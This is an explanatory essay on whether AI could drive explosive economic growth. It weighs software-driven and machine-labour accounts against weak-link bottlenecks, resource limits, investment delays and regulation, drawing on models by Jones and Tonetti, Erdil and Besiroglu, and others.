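80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* separates a "faster" view, in which better algorithms drive the change, from a "slower" one, in which the change depends on chips and robots. Economists tend to hold the slower view, while the faster one is more common among people from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science. The table compares the two views, and the slower one represents the machine-labour economy.

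| | Machine-labour economy | Software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | the number of workers and their equipment | the quality of AI, and the number of copies each chip can run |
| Where the loop runs | the whole economy | a few AI laboratories |
| What it must build | robots, chip factories, power plants | at first, only software |
| How long it takes | 5 to 20 years | 3 to 12 months |
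| What people would see first | heavy investment, then rising output | AI improving faster on the same chips |
| What would count against it | slow growth despite cheap machines that can do most jobs | returns to software research below 1 |

Even in the faster account, AI progress isn't instant, because experiments and training take time. 80,000 Hours cites a central estimate of three years' worth of AI progress in one year. If a given set of chips can run three times as many AI workers with each year of progress, three years' worth would turn 10 million workers into 270 million, and each would also be more capable. Meanwhile, life outside the laboratory could look much as it does now.

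80,000 Hours illustrates the slower account with Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts with AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks. Within five years, world output has doubled and is growing at 20% a year. After fifteen years, there are 500 billion AI workers, and output is 30 times its original size and growing at 50% a year. This is still explosive growth, but people would see it coming in investment, electricity demand and wages for jobs that machines can't yet do.

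Early signs may not distinguish the two accounts, since today's heavy spending on chips fits both. A better test would be whether algorithms keep improving when computing power stays fixed. So far, laboratories have almost always increased computing power while improving their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress only helps in larger training runs. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon gain little from new algorithms, and estimates of r based on past data would be too optimistic.

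Either account could be right even if the other is wrong. If r were 0.5 for every technology, a software explosion would fade, but the economy could still accelerate once fixed inputs earned less than half of income. Conversely, AI might improve rapidly at AI research while remaining poor at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, and expect it to be most likely in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

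A narrow acceleration could also be short. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. AI may quickly exhaust improvements like this, and further progress would then depend on parts of the problem where AI is less helpful.

### More minds or better minds?

The division between more workers and better minds is less clear than the table suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, superintelligence could mean AIs with much greater insight than people, but also AIs about as smart as people with other advantages, such as thinking sixty times faster, copying themselves instantly and sharing whatever one copy learns. Yudkowsky likewise includes well-coordinated groups among the smarter-than-human "agencies" his argument covers. By that standard, the machine workforce in the growth models could be superintelligent as a group even if each machine were only about as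 smart as a person.

If a large, well-organised group counts as superintelligent, then humanity was already superintelligent compared with any one person, and Kremer's population loop was a very slow intelligence explosion. A definition this broad makes the term much less useful. It seems better to reserve "superintelligent" for groups that can solve problems that more people with more time could not solve.

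Yudkowsky uses a chess match to illustrate how poorly numbers can substitute for ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its members could have done alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the match considerably weaker evidence. AI copies might also combine their abilities much better than people do, because they could pass on a skill directly instead of relying on speech and writing.

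Growth models usually don't distinguish between more minds and better ones. They add up "effective labour", in which a better mind counts as several ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, multiply the number of AI researchers by their capability raised to a power, which older data put at between 0.15 and 0.3. One extra point on the capability index is then equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies, and sixteen points are equivalent to having 11 to 120 times as many. The same growth curve could therefore describe a billion mediocre researchers or a few million brilliant ones.

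Once the number of researchers reaches Trammell's ceiling, the most that can usefully work at the same time, extra copies add nothing, but better researchers may still speed up progress. A forecast based only on effective labour would leave out this difference.

Either process could also start the other. AI workers earn money that pays for more chips, and more chips allow more research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within a single AI company long before it shows up in national statistics, and that it is already happening. Davidson and colleagues' network model combines the same loops across the whole economy.

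A software explosion could not continue without the physical economy. 80,000 Hours suggests that without robots, people would eventually have more AI advice than they could use, and another chip would earn less than it cost to make. The new AI would then be most valuable for designing and building robots.

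## Would the tasks machines cannot do hold growth back?

Robots might become able to do most physical jobs and still leave some work to people. If that work is essential, it limits total output however many machines there are. Economists call essential tasks "weak links" when productivity at them improves slowly.

Michael Kremer, who also built the population model, published an influential version of the idea in 1993. His O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) uses weak links to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, because a problem at one stage of production can sharply reduce the output of the whole chain.

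Suppose machines do one task and people do another. Both start with one unit of output, and each earns half of all income. If the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma) between the tasks is 0.5, total output Y depends on machine output M and human output H as follows:

1/Y = ½ · (1/M) + ½ · (1/H)

As M grows without limit, the first term disappears and Y approaches 2H. Unlimited output of one task therefore only doubles the total.

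| Machine output | Total, σ = 0.3 | Total, σ = 0.5 | Total, σ = 1 | Machine task's share of income, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 1% |
| unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | unlimited | 0% |

The last column shows Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. As machine output becomes plentiful, its price falls so far that people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. The rest goes to the human task, so that task's slow improvement increasingly limits growth in the whole economy. If machine output grows by 30% a year while human output stays the same, total growth starts at 15% but falls below 3% once machine output has risen tenfold.

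### How much would unlimited AI add?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend this reasoning to the whole US economy. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed several times. The numbers here come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another version is named.

If AI did tasks that earn a share s of GDP infinitely well, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

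(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work. The table shows the rise in GDP calculated with their formula.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third) | Half of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
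| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% | 196% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

The paper reports 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but its formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a newer essay by Jones, where replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

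These gains are surprisingly small for infinite productivity, but they assume that nothing else changes. In the cognitive example, half of the workforce would no longer be needed for its old work, and in the formula they stay idle. If they could all do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already there, the gain would rise from 19% to 48% at σ = 0.3, and from 50% to 100% at σ = 0.5. The formula therefore describes the immediate effect better than the effect after people have changed jobs.

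### What past automation suggests

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Firms switch a task to machines when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using people, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes later, because the task then improves at the pace of machines instead of people.

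Growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) is therefore a baseline plus an extra amount from machines:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

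The calculation requires an estimate of how many tasks firms had automated at each date, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

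The results depend heavily on this estimate:

| Assumption (private business) | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | at least 2.2 | at least 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | at least 3.6 | at least 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | at least 6.2 | at least 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | at least 0.1 | not given |

If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the evidence that machines improved faster than people almost vanishes. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti joked that using ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. In that draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people in every industry studied, but by March the figure was 3 points. The general conclusion, that growth requires automating more tasks and not just improving existing machines, is more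 convincing than the 87% figure.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add the feedback between research and output to the model, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both. They use the pessimistic research estimates of λ = 1 and φ = −2, and an elasticity of 0.3. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their past pace. In the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

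| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosive growth, after more than 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks stay human forever | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep 3% of tasks forever. The long-run outcome in this slow case is also much less certain than the next few decades. In a version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth eventually approaches

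Φ · n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ (capital phi) measures the overall strength of the feedback. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, as in the simulation, the result is 19% a year. If Φ were 0.9, it would be 9%, and if Φ were 1 or more, growth would explode. A small error in estimating Φ could therefore change the long-run forecast completely, although growth would still take a very long time to get there.

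In the computer-like case, Φ is 2.06. A simple growth equation with feedback this strong would reach infinity after about 23 years, but the simulation takes about 40 because of the weak links. The simulation's dates are too early for the real economy because it starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual long-run rate. However, growth is faster in newer runs of the model. In the Jones (2026) slides for a 1 May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the computer-like case reaches 13% by about 2040.

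So the weak-link model doesn't rule out explosive growth. It makes such growth depend on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks.

### How well do we know the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily capital can replace labour. One review of many such studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, while two recent papers give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Firms can respond to higher wages by automating new tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these figures as upper limits for σ.

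Models of AI-driven growth usually set σ higher, between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 increases the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19% to 89%. The uncertainty is greater for research, where estimates of how easily computing power can replace researchers range from not at all to very easily.

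All these estimates come from ordinary variation in wages, prices and equipment between firms or over time. They can show what happens when machines become somewhat cheaper, but the formula applies the result to infinitely productive machines, for which the elasticity could be quite different. With enough time and a strong enough incentive, firms might redesign a product so that it no longer needs the scarce task. A few tasks might also have no substitute, and we might not have noticed because they have never been scarce.

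Computing is the best example of a very large change. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Jones and Tonetti see this fall as the result to expect if the elasticity, σ, is below 1. But if σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, even a tenfold rise in computing per unit of output would have cut their share of income by more than 99%, far more than it actually fell. Computers may have taken over new tasks fast enough to offset most of that loss, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, or σ may be closer to 1. The fall in the share is therefore consistent with the weak-link account but is little help in estimating σ.

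### Would the links give way one at a time or together?

Critics of the slow simulation mostly accept that weak links exist, but question whether past automation is a good guide to how long they will last. A combine harvester can't do a typist's job, so people had to invent a separate machine for almost every task, but an AI that can learn any job would be different. The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that learning now carries over from one task to another, and that the paper misses this because its data end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

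If machines could do every human job, σ would matter much less, because machine workers could move into whichever task was scarcest and investors could build more of them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the related suggestion of adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input that investment can increase.

Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 35% if machines did half of the economy's tasks infinitely well, and 3.6-fold if they did 95% of them infinitely well. Automating the last 5% would remove the limit on output. Jones likewise writes in the abstract of the essay behind the talk that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority" of weak links. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the last few tasks will take decades to automate or will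 be automated within a few years of each other.

There is some support for the idea that productivity gains from AI come in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. In this model, productivity does not rise in a straight line as AI improves. This is a theoretical result about how firms organise work, so it can't show how soon AI will be able to do all the steps.

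Evidence from particular jobs is more mixed. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans. This is a good example of narrow automation making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it is weak evidence about AI that could do those tasks too.

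Human judgement in research may also be a weaker obstacle than it seems. Jones writes that computers can calculate quickly, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. But in the Anthropic test described earlier, Claude already chose a better next step than the human researcher more than half the time. Progress in work done at a computer doesn't show, though, that robots will soon be able to do physical work such as rewiring an old building.

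### Can innovation target the bottlenecks?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey objects that firms would direct their research at the bottlenecks, because those would be the most profitable tasks to automate. The cost disease strengthens this incentive. In the two-task example, the human task's share of income rises from half to 91% as machine output grows tenfold. But schools and care homes have been expensive for decades, and that has not been enough to get most of their work automated. Coey's argument holds only if AI makes those tasks easier to automate as well as more profitable.

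Complementary tasks may even help automation spread. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by collecting data on the tasks they do. When σ is below 1, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the cost disease, so capital's share of income rises. If σ is high, capital may flow to a few tasks that machines already do well, which leaves the other tasks without data.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that bottlenecks don't rule out a singularity in the innovation-network model if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of the speed needed. When machines are plentiful and capital's share of income is stable, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds about x/(1 − σ) to growth. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% a year, the historical rate, adds 2.4 percentage points. Growth of 30% would require automating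 about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. After ten years at that pace, people would do about 2% of all tasks, down from 19% today.

Such a pace has no precedent for the whole economy, but it is roughly the pace we would expect if machines learned to do most human jobs within a decade. It would also require enough machines to do the newly automated work, so better software alone couldn't produce it.

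### Could people remain a weak link by choice?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some kinds of work for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Machines may not be able to do some of this work for a long time. In other cases, such as sport, customers may want a person even if a machine could do the work better.

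Bayesian Investor replies that care and sport might stay human, but that industrial growth doesn't depend on them. This is right as far as production goes, because a robot factory needs steel, chips and electricity, but not care or sport. If machines can make more machines without human help, a shortage of services provided by people can't stop them.

The tasks machines cannot do could still limit how much people benefit from growth. Suppose consumers spend half of their income on machine-made goods and half on services from people, and σ between the two is 0.5. If the supply of goods grows 100-fold while the supply of services stays the same, consumption in effect only doubles. Measured consumption growth would fade too, because the fast-growing goods would make up a shrinking share of spending. Investment in new machines also counts towards GDP, so GDP could keep growing quickly as long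 as people reinvested a large share of income. But they would have less reason to reinvest if more goods hardly made them better off, unless they wanted the machines for another purpose, such as an arms race.

This limit would be permanent only if people kept preferring human services at very high prices. In the example, when goods are ten times as plentiful, an hour of human service costs 100 times as much relative to goods as at the start. Some people would surely pay that for a nurse or a live concert, but many might accept a machine instead, as most listeners already accept recorded music. If enough people did, σ would be higher and the limit much weaker. Nobody has yet had to choose between a capable robot carer and a human one at such prices, so we don't know how strong the preference is.

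The supply of human services could also grow a lot before it limited economic growth. If a tenth of workers provided these services today and machines took over all other work, up to ten times as many people could provide them.

Human oversight is a more serious candidate for a permanent weak link, because it is part of production itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, people checking the results, would prevent a singularity. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, however, if checking now earned 1% of income, output could still rise about 7-fold with σ at 0.3 and 100-fold with σ at 0.5. A 100-fold rise over fifteen years would mean growth of 36% a year. A period of explosive growth is therefore possible even if a permanent human task rules out infinite output.

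## Would resources, delays or rules stop it first?

Obstacles other than permanently human tasks could also delay growth or keep it from accelerating at all. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews nine reasons why AI that can replace most human labour might not raise growth to 30% a year. The table's middle column gives their verdict on whether each reason would block explosive growth, and the last column shows how each would affect growth if it were right.

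| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? | Effect if right |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | unlikely | delays growth, or prevents it if nearly all states agree |
| Land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough | unlikely | slows growth, and may prevent acceleration |
| Automation will be slow | unlikely | delays growth and spreads it out |
| Unreliable AI will need human supervision | unlikely | caps output until AI is reliable |
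| Statistics will miss the growth | unlikely | hides growth |
| Research is harder than it seems | very unlikely | prevents acceleration, but not fast copying |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | very unlikely | caps consumption |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | very unlikely | gives a general reason for doubt |
| Physics sets a limit | very unlikely | caps output |

Some of these objections are easy to answer, but those about resources, delays and rules are harder to dismiss. Computers, electricity and cars left growth in rich countries near 2% a year, but none of them allowed investment to multiply labour. Statisticians miss some output, such as free online services, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

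### How much room is left on Earth?

A ceiling on the size of the economy still allows fast growth until the economy gets close to it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much room is left if technology never uses land or energy more efficiently. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. They also estimate that, within known physical limits, computers on Earth could do the work of 10^17 human brains, about ten million times the present population.

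| Ceiling | Room to grow | Doublings | Time to reach it at 30% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | 67 times | 6 | 16 years | 142 years |
| Solar energy | 1,100 times | 10 | 27 years | 237 years |
| Computing | 10 million times | 23 | 61 years | 545 years |

Even the lowest ceiling allows sixteen years of explosive growth. The estimates are rough, and nobody could cover the whole planet with solar panels. But if only a tenth of the energy were usable, the ceiling would be just over three doublings lower, which is nine years of growth at 30%.

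Ordinary growth would reach the same limits later. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Samuel Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that a century of growth at 3.5% would make the world economy about thirty times larger. Morris thinks an economy that size would need more of the resources people now use than the Earth has. People would therefore have to find substitutes at either growth rate, but at 30% they would have thirteen years instead of a hundred.

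A scarce resource can also slow growth long before it runs out. On pessimistic research estimates, growth accelerates only while fixed inputs earn less than a third of income. Land and other natural resources may earn about 5% at first, but if other inputs are poor substitutes for them, their share rises as they become scarcer. Suppose their supply is fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Once all other inputs have grown tenfold, output has grown only sevenfold and resources earn 34% of income, which is enough to stop the acceleration. Without better technology, output could never exceed 20 times its original level.

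This example is pessimistic because people can expand the supply of most resources. They can build on more land, collect more sunlight and mine poorer ores, though each takes more equipment. Binder estimates that the extra capital needed for mining and energy would lengthen an automated industry's doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.4 years. Scarce resources are more likely to slow growth gradually than to stop it suddenly. A rising share of income going to the owners of land, energy and minerals would be an early sign of this slowdown.

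Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk of a bottleneck from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farmers, with one major bottleneck in that time, when population stopped rising with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure after looking at particular resources. That is reasonable, because a single past bottleneck is very weak evidence, but looking at particular resources could miss a bottleneck that nobody has thought of.

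### What if each round of feedback takes time?

People have to build a machine before it can help build the next one, and as Roodman noted, such delays rule out infinite output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that every round of feedback takes at least some minimum time. Only finitely many rounds can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

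A true singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, they also become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit. There is then no singularity, even though about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years.

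Ord shows that the size of each gain matters little for this result. Adding the same amount each round is enough for a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough, and even enormous gains won't produce one otherwise.

Fixed rounds can still produce faster-than-exponential growth. The economy in the table starts at size 1 and grows at 10% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In the last two columns, the economy can use its gains only at the end of each round.

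| Years | No delay | One-year rounds | Five-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 15 | – | 16,000 | 6.1 |
| 20 | – | more than 10^100 | 24 |
| 25 | – | – | 324 |

With no delay, growth reaches 30% a year after about seven years. One-year rounds postpone this to the ninth year, and five-year rounds postpone it until after the fifteenth. The delay keeps the model from reaching infinity, but growth is still explosive, and the economy would still reach physical limits soon afterwards.

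Ord thinks the time each round of AI improvement takes will probably reach a minimum. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds but affect only a small part of AI research. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. If each round improves AI by a constant percentage, growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter and becomes exponential once they can't get any shorter. Progress eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability. Even without acceleration, research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

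### Children, factories and experiments

Human generations show how strict such limits can be. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, however advanced the technology, and parents can raise only so many children. If every couple raised six children to adulthood and a generation lasted 28 years, the population would triple each generation, growing by 4% a year. So the population loop could never have produced von Foerster's infinite population, even if people had kept having large families.

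Factories have a similar but much higher limit. A factory can make only so many machines a year, so a construction delay lowers the growth rate. Suppose the machine workforce would double every year if new machines could start work as soon as someone paid for them. A one-year delay would cut annual growth from 100% to 56%, a two-year delay to 41% and a five-year delay to 25%.

Erdil and Besiroglu write that investment delays of a few years would cause only "a minor reduction" in growth. This is too optimistic for an economy near the threshold, where a two-year delay would cut growth from 30% to 20%. But they are right that delays alone wouldn't bring growth back to today's rate. Better technology could also make each factory more productive, so growth could still accelerate despite the delays.

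Growth can keep accelerating even when experiments are slow, as in the table, because each round of experiments can produce more progress than the last. A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, but researchers can run many trials at once and choose better drugs to test. Growth can accelerate this way until adding more teams stops helping.

### Would people save and firms adopt fast enough?

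Even if machines could double every year, their owners might prefer to spend the income. In the standard economic model of saving,

growth of consumption = (return on investment − impatience) / θ

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, especially when θ is high.

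Suppose a dollar of capital produces 45 cents of output a year and loses 5 cents to wear, leaving a return of 40%. With impatience at 2%, growth is 38% if θ is 1, but people have to reinvest 96% of output. If θ is 2, growth is 19% and they reinvest 53%. If θ is 4, growth is 9.5%.

So a high return doesn't guarantee explosive growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu note that saving could rise if automation concentrates wealth among people who save a lot, or if governments invest heavily for military reasons.

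Investment in AI also depends on consumer demand. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. The consumer market would then shrink relative to the economy, which could leave too little profit to pay for further AI innovation. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, the economist Diane Coyle argues more broadly that growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants, but most economic studies of AI consider only how much more the economy could produce.

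These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary consumer demand would support decades of explosive growth, but weaker reasons to rule out a shorter boom driven by investment. Hammond warns that if owners spent all their income on more capital, it would lead to collapsing profits and useless investment, like China's empty cities. That could end a boom, but several doublings might come first.

Firms may also be slow to use machines that already exist. Conversable Economist includes organisational and political change among the weak links that could hold AI back. A firm has to reorganise work around a new technology, and the gains may take a long time to appear. Hammond cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one lasting change in the pace of US productivity growth over 130 years. It came around 1930, about half a century after the first power stations, when electricity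 was already in large-scale use.

How much a slow transition matters depends on how much output eventually rises. For growth to average at least 30% a year, a tenfold rise must take less than nine years, but a 10,000-fold rise can take 35. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition from AI's first large effects on the economy to full automation. Since automating the last tasks raises output most, growth could also be slow at first and extremely fast near the end. But a slow transition would probably prevent explosive growth if resources or tasks that still need humans capped output at ten times today's level.

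### Fast progress in AI, slower growth in GDP

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep leaping ahead, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Standard theory allows much faster growth, they agree, but only if all of these assumptions hold:

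- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on scarce goods or human services.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 17%. But they are not independent, because AI capable enough to automate research would probably also help to automate the rest of the economy and defend against cyber attacks.

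Not all of the assumptions are necessary. Copying sufficiently cheap machine workers could by itself raise growth above 10%, without an explosion in technology. A single cyber attack that permanently destroyed 5% of output would set back an economy growing at 15% by only about four months. Attacks would have to do similar damage almost every year to hold growth below 10%.

The first assumption is the most doubtful over such a short period. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulations with the GATE model give growth above 20% once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, and above 30% once it has automated about 50–70%. If those simulations are right, growth this fast doesn't require automating the whole economy, but AI would still have to automate a large part of it within a few years, including much physical work.

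Moll and Imas suggest starting from how much richer people will be in 15 years instead of guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year or, if growth stays at 2% for the first five years, an average of 6.1% for the next ten. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This helps check casual predictions, but a surprising result isn't evidence against one. China sustained growth of 10% a year for decades, a rate that increases output tenfold in 24 years, although China could use technology that already existed elsewhere.

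They also point out that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. That model, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers only 2026 to 2030 and mainly the automation of cognitive work, so it supports scepticism about the next few years more than about the late 2030s.

Moll has also bet on a related view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year up to the end of 2033. Those odds favour anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is below 20%, so the bet is weaker evidence of confidence than the words "extremely unlikely".

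### Could governments hold it back?

Governments could limit the largest training runs, forbid AI from doing certain jobs without supervision, or use copyright law to restrict training data. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay AI's economic effects but doubt the rules would last for decades. Limits on computing power become less effective as software improves. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a system just above the legal limit would need only a tenth as much computing power within two and a half to four and a half years.

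Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints out of the country despite export bans, and skilled workers left illegally. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading, but it is weak evidence about rules on using the technology at home, because England was not trying to prevent that use.

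Refusing building permits would slow a machine-labour economy much more than a software intelligence explosion, because a machine-labour economy depends on more physical construction. Most governments already control who may build mines, power stations and robot factories, and a developer could not hide a large network of them the way it might hide a training run.

Competition between states makes lasting restraint difficult. If one country's economy grows by 30% a year and another's by 3%, the ratio of the first to the second rises about tenfold in a decade. The slower country would have a strong reason to drop its restrictions or to stop its rival. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI with nuclear weapons, which states have controlled only imperfectly, rather than with nuclear power, which many have restricted heavily.

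Some people would accept slower growth in exchange for safety. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that the money America has invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, so the country could afford to lose it. This is a good answer to fears about wasted investment, but it wouldn't persuade someone who expects explosive growth, because they would also count the future output a country gives up. A pause would only postpone that output, though, and a country might reasonably accept a delay to reduce the danger.

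Restrictions in one country are therefore likely only to delay explosive growth. Preventing it would require a broad and lasting agreement. Such an agreement may be unlikely, but purely economic models can't show this because they leave out politics.

### How far can we trust the models?

Hammond objects to the models themselves. He calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of assuming that investment can multiply every important input. In the simplest model, growth is steady only under the knife-edge condition that doubling capital exactly doubles output.

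He is right about the very long run, but growth could be fast for a few decades even if the assumption holds only approximately. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.9 instead of 1. Ignoring wear, growth that started at 30% would still be 19% after capital had increased a hundredfold. If technology also improved, growth could accelerate, because fixed inputs would earn only 10% of income, well below the one-third threshold.

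Hammond doubts that research would remain productive enough for this. His example is a pizzeria that reinvests its profits to make pizza more efficiently. Eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and most of what the pizzeria learned is no use for making them. So growth in one firm or product need not lead to accelerating growth in the whole economy. But Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of research returns from the whole US economy, which should already reflect ideas that don't carry over from one product to another.

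Hammond expects AI to bring a temporary speed-up. Philippon's evidence suggests that technology improves by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, until a major invention raises that amount. If technology now improves by 2% a year and AI multiplied the yearly gain by five, growth in technology would jump to 10%. After ten years technology would have doubled, so the same yearly gain would be only 5%. This pattern could well continue if people remain essential to research, but it is a weaker guide to an economy where every rise in output pays for more machine researchers.

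Hammond also argues that existing institutions couldn't survive such rapid change. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy grew by 10% a year, and by around 15% in single years, but Hammond replies that China started from a low base. He writes that a person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. Political upheaval could interrupt growth, but we can't tell from this comparison what growth rate would make upheaval likely.

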